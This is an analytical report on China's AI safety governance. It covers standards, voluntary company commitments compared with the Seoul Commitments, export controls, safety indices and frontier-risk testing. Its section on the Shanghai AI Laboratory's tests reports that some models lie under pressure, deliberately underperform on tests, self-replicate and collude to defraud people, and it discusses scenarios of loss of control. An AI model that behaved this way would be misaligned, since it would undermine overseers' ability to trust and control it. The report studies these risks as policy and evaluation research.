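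The filing regime offers some support to those who think China takes AI safety seriously. Regulators see models before the public does and can keep them off the market, a power that many people worried about catastrophic risk want their own governments to have. But the regime also makes the missing tests harder to explain. Regulators could presumably add questions about weapons to the assessment by revising a technical document, without a new law, but they do not seem to have done so in the first three years. Part of the reason may be that regulators can use a question bank to check whether a model refuses to answer, but measuring how much it would help a determined amateur is much harder. Sheehan and Singer describe China's testing of frontier risks as behind that of the United States.

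### From the framework to standards

Companies have to pass an assessment based on the technical document behind the filing tests, even though that document was not a law or even a national standard. A low-ranking document can therefore have real force if a regulator tests against it, which is why what TC260 did with its framework matters.

Concordia AI found that the draft AI Safety Standards System of January 2025, the plan for putting Framework 1.0 into practice, included potential standards on loss of control and on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. China published the final versions of its first national standards on AI security later that year. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reported that these standards, like their drafts, addressed current harms and not emerging frontier risks.

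Labelling went furthest, as standards on marking AI-generated content are in force and the CAC has enforced the labelling rules. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that the CAC penalised apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for violations. The standards added detail to an existing legal duty, since Article 12 of the Interim Measures had required providers to label images and video more than a year before Framework 1.0. The framework's entries on weapons and loss of control were not based on any such duty.

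The standard on grading risks has moved more slowly. TC260 sought drafters for it ten days after Framework 2.0 came out, and in April 2026 the committee still listed the classification and grading of AI applications among its priorities for the year, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The name suggests that such a standard would mainly sort uses of AI, so it might not cover a very capable model that nobody has applied yet.

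China's existing register is based on a system's influence on the public. Framework 1.0 proposed registering systems above a capability threshold, which would suit frontier AI better, but the proposal seems to have produced no domestic rule.

There are some signs that the people who write the standards are moving toward addressing frontier risks. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a group on AI safety standards. Its vice-chairs come from the computer emergency response centre, a research institute of the police ministry, a state centre for security evaluation and CAICT. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

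The safety of AI agents was another of TC260's priorities for 2026. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a TC260 report that proposed eight standards on agents, six of them for the next one to two years. The TC260 report mostly covers operational problems such as leaked data and unauthorised tool use. It also includes limits on agents' autonomy and ways to intervene in a running system, which Concordia AI reads as a sign of some concern about losing human control. If regulators later tested agents against such a standard, it would be the first of these texts to put safeguards against loss of control into practice.

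### Changes in the law since late 2025

On 22 September 2025, a week after Framework 2.0 came out, TC260 published guidelines on responding to AI emergencies. They distinguish between harmful content, data incidents and attacks on AI systems, and grade each incident on four levels of severity. The top level includes AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. Under the guidelines, companies should prepare response teams and drills, monitor their models, suspend a service if necessary and notify regulators of significant incidents.

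Concordia AI found brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks in the guidelines, but none to loss of control or other kinds of dangerous misuse. A company could follow the guidelines fully and still have no plan for a model that copies itself onto outside servers. The teams and reporting channels would still be useful in such a case, and the committee could add to the list of incidents later. But the committee left the framework's takeover scenario out of these emergency guidelines for companies.

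The following month, on 28 October, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress passed an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that would take effect on 1 January 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2025), a monthly digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. A new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and the supply of data and computing power, and to improving ethical guidelines, risk monitoring and safety oversight. According to Concordia AI, the article creates no new obligations for developers and doesn't address specific risks such as cyberattacks using AI.

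The government can regulate much faster when it wants to. In September 2025 Framework 2.0 warned of emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots, and by April 2026 the government had issued a regulation on such services that bans AI partners for minors. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou 2026), a law firm's survey of the field, lists it as the latest addition to a system of AI regulation that has basically taken shape. The entry on weapons of mass destruction had been in the framework a year longer but had led to no comparable regulation.

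The CAC and other agencies then issued guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), these list "operational loss of control" as a security risk alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities. The phrase may therefore mean little more than an agent deleting the wrong files. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour, and users should keep the final say over agents' decisions. Still, these steps would also help against worse behaviour, and they come from the regulator itself, not only its standards committee. Reuters writes that the guidelines "require" these measures but mentions no penalty for developers that ignore them.

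In *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), issued on 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those whose export China bans or restricts. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The public had until 15 November to comment, but with immediate effect, a company must register the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value before exporting any of the listed technologies.

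The official reasons for the AI export controls are close to the worries of people concerned with catastrophic risk. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the controls were meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control (ifeng, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). The ministries would restrict the export of AI-assisted methods for finding software vulnerabilities and ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, which the spokesperson said non-state groups could use against critical infrastructure. Most of the listed technologies have specific technical indicators, which makes the list the closest thing in Chinese law to the threshold register of Framework 1.0.

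But the proposed controls apply only when technology leaves China, so they would not stop a company from developing the same malware tool at home. They also leave open the easiest ways for a foreigner to use a Chinese model. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reports that access through an API or an app falls outside the controls on large models. Open-sourcing a listed AI technology would qualify for an automatic licence, and anything already published is exempt. The list also includes methods of making solar cells, so protecting Chinese industry was probably one of its purposes, though the spokesperson presented it as routine management that targets no particular country.

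China has been discussing a general AI law for years. Its cabinet, the State Council, listed one as "under preparation" in May 2024, but two months later an official of the legislature signalled that lawmakers would proceed in small steps, and Concordia AI saw no urgency in the plans for 2025. But in August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader legislation.

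In November the economic planning agency announced plans for laws on data, computing power and algorithms, and for safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports. Rules that apply from the development stage could cover the laboratory models that the Interim Measures exempt. The agency gave no text or timetable, and the reports mention no test that a model would have to pass.

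## The safety commitments signed by Chinese AI companies

The voluntary commitments of December 2024 cover in-house development and open-source releases, which China's filing rules do not cover. The 17 companies promised to manage risks throughout development and to take "appropriate" safety measures when they publish a model. But they did not promise to hold back a model that turns out to be too dangerous, which the companies that signed the Seoul Commitments had promised seven months earlier.

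### How the commitments came about

CAICT drafted the text and published it through AIIA, according to CAICT's 2026 report on how industry should govern AI safety, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*. The think tank and the alliance are hard to tell apart. CAICT led the institutions that founded AIIA in 2017, and in 2025 Yu Xiaohui was both president of CAICT and secretary-general of AIIA. New America's *Translation* (2019), which introduces an earlier AIIA pledge, describes the alliance as apparently "pseudo-official". By then AIIA had more than 250 regular members, and its vice-chairs included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei.

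*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the creators of the Seoul Commitments, the international version, approached Chinese companies before the summit in May 2024, but only the start-up Zhipu signed there. Singer believes the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one because some of the wording is identical. In Singer's view, China often starts a domestic project in the Communist Party's own language before joining an international one, because ideas last longer in Chinese politics if they can be traced to Chinese roots. Singer therefore hoped that more Chinese companies would later sign the Seoul text.

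The 17 signatories include most of the leading Chinese model developers of the time: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Zhipu, MiniMax and ByteDance's cloud business. They also include the facial recognition company Megvii, the speech technology company iFlytek, the security company 360 and two state-owned telecoms groups. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, did not sign. Because the signatories were so varied, CAICT had to write commitments that both telecoms operators and frontier AI developers could make.

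The signatories begin by saying they want to seize new opportunities for development. They call self-discipline "key to earning the trust of the global community", so they had foreign readers in mind from the start.

### The six promises

Under the first commitment, each company names a leader responsible for AI safety and security and sets up specialised teams to assess risks. It also defines "realistic safety risk baselines" and writes down how it will identify and reduce risks. The Chinese word translated as "realistic" is closer to "fitting actual needs", and each company decides what it needs. These baselines are the nearest thing in the commitments to a red line, but the signatories did not say what they would do with a model that failed to meet a baseline.

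A safety team also needs enough authority to delay a product, but a company could technically keep this promise with a team that has no influence. CAICT acknowledges in its 2026 report that AI safety in large companies usually belongs to one business department, which then has trouble coordinating research, legal and IT staff across the group.

The same commitment includes the promise on open source, which matters more in China than elsewhere because several signatories publish the weights of their best models. Any useful measure has to come before publication. "Appropriate" measures could mean removing dangerous knowledge from the model or adding a licence that forbids misuse.

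The second commitment is to test models before every release or update, using simulations and red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. For large models, the companies give priority to testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These tests show whether a model is reliable enough for a hospital or a bank, but a company could test thoroughly for bad medical advice without ever checking whether the model helps people make pathogens. Singer writes that both the Chinese and the Seoul signatories promised red-teaming to identify severe threats, but only the Seoul text mentions such threats.

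The third and fourth commitments, on data and infrastructure, are the most specific. The companies promised to detect poisoned training data, encrypt operational data, control access to it and stop models from leaking private information. They also promised to monitor the hardware and software that their AI systems run on, carry out regular penetration tests (simulated break-ins) and prepare for incidents. Most of this is ordinary cybersecurity, which would make a dangerous model somewhat harder to steal or sabotage but would help little if the company published the model's weights.

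Under the fifth commitment, companies disclose their safety measures and describe a model's capabilities, suitable uses and limitations. They can warn the public of risks through model documentation or service agreements. This is a weak requirement because few users read service agreements.

The sixth commitment, on research, contains the only reference to AI that people cannot control. The signatories promised to assess "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" in frontier applications, such as agents and robots, and to share their findings with the public. As in Framework 1.0, "uncontrollable" might refer to a malfunction or to something much worse. The signatories did not say what they would do if they found such elements.

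### The Seoul Commitments compared

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul Commitments on 21 May 2024 on behalf of 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The two governments published the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which lists existing good practices and then eight numbered commitments.

The Chinese text mostly resembles the opening list. There the Seoul signatories also promised red-teaming, public information about a model's capabilities and limitations, research on risks to society, and the use of AI against the world's greatest challenges. The numbered commitments contain the part that CAICT left out. The first four make up a procedure for severe risks:

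1. The company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explains how it chose them and gives examples.
3. It explains how it will keep risks below those thresholds.
4. It continues to develop or deploy the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below them. If nothing can bring the risk down far enough, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

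The other four cover investment in better methods, responsibility within the company, public transparency and the role of outsiders.

| Subject | Chinese commitments | Seoul Commitments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | AI models in general, with testing priorities for large ones | Frontier models only |
| Limits on risk | "Realistic" baselines | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples |
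| Response to a model over the limit | None specified | No development or deployment if mitigations fail |
| Testing | Red-teaming before release, mainly for reliability | Internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats |
| Security | Data and infrastructure | Cybersecurity and insider threats, especially to unreleased weights |
| Open source | "Appropriate" safety measures | No separate promise |
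| Outside scrutiny | Disclosure to the public and other stakeholders | Public disclosure, more detail for governments, and an account of any role outsiders have in assessing risks |
| Deadline | None | A published safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 |

Suppose a company's testers find that a new model gives expert help to an amateur trying to make a virus more contagious. If the company signed the Seoul commitments and set a sensible threshold for biological weapons, it has promised to fix the problem or withhold the model. If it signed only the Chinese text, it could record the risk, apply whatever measures it considers appropriate, mention misuse in the documentation and release the model without clearly breaking its commitments.

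The Seoul procedure also has weaknesses. Companies choose their own thresholds, judge for themselves whether a model has crossed one and may revise their approach as long as they explain why. The commitments are voluntary, and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of leading Western companies still had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who makes the decision. Even so, outsiders can hold a company to a published threshold much more easily than to a promise to set a baseline that fits its needs.

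The Chinese commitments closely mirror the Seoul Commitments on general good practice, but they omit the provision that matters most for catastrophic risk, which concerns thresholds and withholding a model. CAICT's own summary of the Seoul Commitments also omits this provision, and says the signatories promised to complete specified tests before release.

### Why the Chinese text has no red lines

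Singer suggests an economic reason. The Chinese government wants AI to drive growth, and after its crackdown on technology companies during the COVID years, it wanted to show that it would not overregulate the industry again. Red lines could have looked too restrictive. CAICT's 2026 report fits this explanation. It describes a worldwide shift in attention from broad risks to the safety problems that arise as industry adopts AI, with more emphasis on realising the technology's economic value.

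The Chinese commitments may also lack a promise to stay below a risk threshold because companies cannot easily promise this without knowing how to measure the risk. CAICT considers existing methods for identifying and testing AI risks seriously inadequate, and says the probability of AI being used in biological and chemical weapons is hard to calculate. But the Seoul signatories made the promise despite having the same difficulty and acknowledging that the science was still developing.

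The mix of signatories probably mattered too. A limit on how much a model can help with weapons makes sense for DeepSeek but has little relevance to Megvii's facial recognition business. CAICT could still have written a separate section for frontier developers, as it did with the testing priorities for large models.

Chinese institutions openly discussed red lines. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk framework, written with Concordia AI, that set red lines for several severe risks. By January 2026 CAICT itself was advising companies to decide how much frontier risk they would accept. It gave the example of OpenAI's framework, under which risk levels determine what the company may deploy. Its example of ordinary red lines was Alibaba's compliance rules on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. CAICT was willing to recommend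 thresholds but had not added them to the commitments companies sign. This makes Singer's economic explanation more convincing than the idea that Chinese experts had not thought of thresholds.

### The Chinese companies that signed in Seoul

Three Chinese companies have accepted the stricter promise. Zhipu was among the original 16 signatories in May 2024. MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic AI. That brought the total to 20 signatories, the same number CAICT gave for September 2025.

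Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had also signed the Chinese commitments. MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul text about two months later, so the domestic pledge did not replace the international one for these companies, and the Chinese authorities evidently did not stop them from joining. This supports Singer's expectation that a Chinese version would make it easier to join the foreign one, but only for two start-ups. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) still listed DeepSeek and Alibaba as non-signatories in November 2025, although Alibaba is an investor in two signatories, Zhipu and MiniMax.

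The larger companies may have stayed away for political reasons. Two foreign governments organised the Seoul Commitments, and the signatories agreed to share with their own governments information that they could not publish. Zhipu signed anyway, but a company that Beijing regards as a national champion may have to be more careful about foreign pledges. The larger companies may also simply not have wanted the obligation.

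AI Frontiers judged in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their Seoul promises, although the Future of Life Institute's November list shows that Zhipu had published a framework and was still putting it into practice.

### The new version of July 2025

On 26 July 2025, CAICT led the release of a revised text, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another state think tank took part. CnAISDA hosted the session and named the framework.

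Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference notes that the first five commitments stayed the same. CAICT rewrote the sixth, so that companies now promise to assess the misuse of AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios". It also added a seventh, on taking part in international dialogue, sharing experience of assessing and reducing risks, and teaching people about AI.

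The new text is stronger on misuse because it includes prevention, whereas the companies that signed the 2024 version had promised only research. But CAICT, which led the drafting, did not define the frontier fields or the high-risk scenarios, and the text does not mention the misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear technology. The omission is odd, because CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned explicitly at the same session that advanced AI could help people misuse such technology.

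The new version is weaker on loss of control. Concordia AI points out that the sixth commitment no longer refers to agents and robots. The revision also removed the reference to "uncontrollable elements" in those systems, which had been the only mention of uncontrollable AI. CAICT may have cut the passage to make room for misuse, or because it wanted a more general text. Either way, the revision is hard to describe as a steady move towards Western concerns, because loss of control is one of the main ones.

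The Chinese and English versions, which 汪 (2025) published together on the technology site IT之家, also differ in how they describe self-discipline. In Chinese, it is key to gaining the trust of society, while in English it is a foundation for "gaining the trust of the international community". The drafters seem to have wanted Chinese readers to see a code of conduct for industry and foreign readers to see reassurance.

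AI Frontiers found DeepSeek "conspicuously absent" from this second round, but this may not be a retreat, because it is not clear that any companies signed the new text. According to the text's opening paragraph, the members of CnAISDA launched it, and those members are research institutions. Concordia AI found five companies on the commitments' website in addition to the original 17, and CAICT's January 2026 report counts all 22 as signatories of the December 2024 text. DeepSeek is therefore presumably still bound by its original promises, to whatever extent any signatory is. It is also unclear whether any company has formally accepted the new language on misuse.

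The five new signatories were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None of them is known for frontier models. Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 was one of the most discussed Chinese models of 2026, had still not signed.

### How much a voluntary pledge weighs in China

A promise to AIIA is indirectly a promise to MIIT, the ministry behind both the alliance and CAICT. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes CAICT as central to national AI standards, safety evaluations and the company commitments. A company that ignored the pledge would disappoint an organisation that may later test its models or help write its technical standards. Western companies that signed in Seoul do not have quite this relationship with the British and South Korean governments.

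AIIA had already published a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline in the AI industry in May 2019. According to Singer, this pledge and the recommendations of AIIA working groups in 2019 and 2020 laid the foundation for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the pattern holds, the 2024 commitments could also become the basis for binding rules.

But Article 5 of the 2019 draft, in New America's translation, would have companies ensure that people can supervise an AI system and promptly take it over, "to avoid the negative effects of loss of system control". More than seven years later, no binding rule appears to require a test for this. The draft does not mention deepfakes or recommendation algorithms, the two subjects the government regulated. AIIA's experts evidently influenced regulation, but the government seems to have chosen the subjects according to its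 own priorities. The precedent is therefore a better reason to expect some regulation after a pledge than to expect regulation of catastrophic risk.

CAICT has started to formalise part of the 2024 text by leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risks, with specific requirements for a company's organisation and procedures. This would make the first commitment, on teams and risk management, more concrete. But because the requirements concern how a company organises its work, a company could meet them and still release a dangerous model.

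The state's involvement also makes a signature weaker evidence of concern about catastrophe, because if refusing would annoy a ministry, a company has a reason to sign whether or not it is worried. Signing required little sacrifice, since the companies did not agree to any limit on what they could build. The Seoul signatures of Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are somewhat stronger evidence, because these companies accepted that they might have to give up a model and were under less domestic pressure to sign.

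Chinese laboratories' comments to visitors also suggest that the pledge has limited force by itself. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues report from conversations around the July 2026 conference that frontier laboratories generally treated safety as compliance, found the existing rules burdensome and gave little priority to loss of control. Companies with this attitude will follow a promise if a regulator turns it into a rule, but they have much less reason to go beyond a vague text that no regulator enforces.

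Monitoring so far has relied mostly on companies' own reports. CAICT began collecting examples in March 2025, and by July, 18 companies had disclosed 43 practices, such as how they organise safety teams, set baselines and respond to incidents. Concordia AI found the summaries rather generic, with little detail on individual companies. When CAICT released the new version of the commitments, it said it would also use testing and verification to put them into practice. Six months later, its report still described testing whether companies' disclosures were true as future work.

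In 2026 CAICT launched a new series of safety evaluations and used AIIA to recruit companies, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. These could provide the missing check on whether signatories keep their promises, but CAICT has anonymised most of the results it has reported from its tests. Unless it starts naming companies, the public may not find out what CAICT learns about them.

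## Safety testing and disclosure by Chinese developers

CAICT keeps most of its test results anonymous, but the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory names the models it tests. In July 2025 it published risk thresholds and the results of testing 18 models against them. However, the laboratory has no say in when DeepSeek or Alibaba releases a model, and those companies published very little about dangerous capabilities until the second half of 2026. The laboratory's research is evidence of what Chinese scientists worry about and can measure, but not of how commercial developers behave.

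### The Shanghai framework

The laboratory wrote its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI. The framework covers misuse, accidents, loss of control and systemic risks, such as AI agents that collude to defraud people. It is separate from TC260's similarly named framework.

In this framework, a red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning based on a concrete scenario that could lead to one. Both lines depend on the environment in which a model runs, the source of the threat and the capability that makes the harm possible. For example, a model that can find the mistake in a failed virology experiment poses little risk if only vetted hospital staff can use it, but much more if anyone can download it, including people who want a weapon but lack the training.

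A model that stays below the yellow lines is in the green zone, where the developer can deploy it as usual and keep monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. In the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk. CAICT had left suspension out of the company commitments seven months earlier. But the framework is voluntary, and the laboratory cannot make a company suspend its work.

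In the second edition, from July 2026, the drafters set red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Its measures for the yellow zone are identity checks on users, restrictions on a model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where the model runs. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that none of these measures works once a company has published a model's weights.

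### The tests of July 2025

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models that were available by 10 July 2025. Six came from Alibaba, two from DeepSeek, nine from American companies and one from the French company Mistral. They ranged in size from 7 billion parameters to 685 billion for DeepSeek's models, and 13 had open weights. The laboratory included both standard and reasoning models to find out whether better reasoning brings particular risks.

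| Risk area | What the laboratory tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber offence | Breaking into practice servers; turning a vulnerability into a working attack without help | All models green |
| Biological and chemical | Troubleshooting laboratory protocols; hazardous knowledge, and whether the model refuses to share it | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Most models yellow |
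| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Secretly pursuing a different goal while developing AI | All models green |
| Self-replication | Copying its own weights, code and software environment to other machines | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents working together to defraud people | No zone assigned |

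No model crossed a red line. The reasoning models that reached the yellow zone did so in deception and self-replication, both closely related to loss of control. The laboratory also found that newer models tended to have lower safety scores on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

The result on biological and chemical risks is the hardest to interpret. The laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, which is not the same as finding them dangerous, and it called for more detailed work. Its tests measured knowledge, refusals and troubleshooting, but researchers would have to compare amateurs working with and without a model to find out how much it helps them.

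"Most models" is also a lenient measure when the sample includes old, small models, because the danger depends on the most capable ones. The laboratory tested models that were already available, so no release depended on the results. If a DeepSeek model had crossed a red line, other people would already have downloaded its weights.

Even so, the tests were a clear change. AI Frontiers notes that Chinese researchers had previously paid limited attention to strategic deception and the spread of weapons knowledge. The laboratory used Inspect, the British AI safety institute's testing software, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw its work as converging with British and American evaluations. AI Frontiers still judged the Chinese work far less mature.

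The laboratory updated its tests in February 2026 in version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). It added more complex cyberattack scenarios, studied how agents can go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools, and tested ways of reducing the risks. The update covers cyber offence, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It does not cover biological and chemical risks, where the first round had left the most doubt.

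Other Chinese institutes work on similar problems. The same month, researchers at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented *ForesightSafety Bench*, a benchmark for frontier risks (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). In *The AI arms race has a new front*, the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026) describes how a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models. The laboratory's researchers found that the basic components of a loss of control were already appearing and could be measured.

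This research is good evidence that scientists in state-backed institutions take loss of control seriously, but weaker evidence about how China would act on a bad result. The Shanghai laboratory risked little by publishing unwelcome findings about other organisations' models, and did not include its own Intern models in the 2025 sample.

### Which companies have published a framework

The three Chinese signatories of the Seoul Commitments, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing a safety framework, and none had done so by October. In December, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, listed twelve companies with published frameworks, none of them Chinese. The Future of Life Institute had listed Zhipu as having a framework in November, but according to the evidence sheet for the institute's winter index,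 its researchers could not find a public one.

The Chinese companies were not the only ones to miss the deadline. Eight of the 20 signatories were missing from METR's list, including Mistral.

As of early December 2026, no Chinese signatory appears to have a framework of its own yet. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, has come closest. In November 2026 it published the open-weight framework with Concordia AI, which adapts the Shanghai thresholds to models that anyone can download. Tse and colleagues, who include three Zhipu employees, recommend full release for models in the green zone, staged or restricted release for yellow and no release for red. They also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because attackers can retrain it and its developer cannot recall it. They therefore want developers to test what a well-resourced attacker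 could get out of the model after removing its safeguards.

This advice is demanding and goes well beyond what Zhipu promised in the Chinese commitments. But it is addressed to developers in general and does not commit Zhipu to following it. Tse and colleagues also exclude loss of control from their risk analysis because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. That is reasonable for a supplement on open models, but it means the text cannot serve as Zhipu's complete safety framework.

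Zhipu may have stricter rules that it doesn't publish. It told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had 20 to 30 technical staff working on safety and a written policy to notify a regulator promptly if a model exceeded its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. OpenAI had no written requirement to notify any outside body in that situation. An unpublished threshold could still protect people, but nobody outside the company and the regulator can tell what it is or whether Zhipu has applied it.

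### How good the Western frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would have scored 51%, so unrealistic standards do not fully explain the low scores.

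Stelling and colleagues assessed what twelve companies had written down, which may differ from what the companies do. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most had almost nothing on finding unknown risks, and on loss of control they tended to describe open research questions instead of safeguards. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development.

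A Chinese company without a framework gives outsiders even fewer commitments to hold it to than Cohere does. But the difference between having no framework and having one that scores 18% is smaller than the difference between a company that has its risks under control and one that does not.

Western companies have also become less willing to commit to pausing. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as a model approached their red lines, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors did. Meanwhile, companies were publishing fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, but Chinese law has no comparable requirement, so the difference between American and Chinese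 companies is partly due to law.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June.

| Company | Overall (previous edition) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Existential safety |
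| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (C+) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (C) | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (D) | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D- (D) | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (D-) | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | F (D) | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (D) | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F (not graded) | F | F | F | F |

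The three Chinese companies scored well below the top three American ones, but Zhipu and Alibaba scored higher overall than xAI and Mistral. No company scored above D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping much more capable AI under control.

Zhipu and Alibaba got their best grades for current harms, where both beat Meta. This category includes general safety benchmarks as well as watermarking and privacy, both of which Chinese law already covers. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside testing before release. One would expect this pattern if Chinese companies mostly work on the risks their regulators ask about.

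The reviewers similarly attributed Zhipu's and Alibaba's ratings largely to the Chinese regulatory environment, and described complete deference to government guidance as "complete passivity". A company that waits for Chinese regulators to ask for tests of weapons knowledge or loss of control will probably not run any, even if the government is the right body to set limits on dangerous technology.

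In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers praised Zhipu for being more open than its Chinese peers and having some arrangements for responding to incidents. They also praised Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour. The institute listed no recent progress for DeepSeek. According to the index, Zhipu had indicated the previous winter that it was developing a plan for existential risk, but it still got an F in that category in the summer.

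The index relies mainly on public information, so a company that tests its models in secret can get the same F as one that does no testing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Zhipu answered the institute's survey but Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not. Some indicators also reward taking part in schemes run by the G7 and the European Union, which Chinese companies may have political reasons to avoid. However, the panel included Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, so it was not entirely Western.

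### What recent releases disclose

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm found published safety results for 31 models, and only nine of those had results at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

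These figures probably make the situation look somewhat worse than it is, because they include models from years when few developers anywhere tested for catastrophic risk, and because companies may have run tests without publishing them. Still, results published after launch come too late to help outsiders judge whether a release is safe, and this matters most for open weights. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after the company published the weights. Tse and colleagues cite that paper in warning that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can bypass a model's safeguards.

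On 14 August 2026, Zhipu announced that it would delay releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. During that time, only selected security partners would have access while Zhipu tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Zhipu had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. It also published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities across 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia AI knows the field well, but it is not a detached observer, since it published an open-weight framework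 with Zhipu three months later.

A two-week delay is a small sacrifice for a company. It gives software maintainers time to fix flaws, but it does less to stop later misuse, because a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Zhipu's temporary restrictions with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

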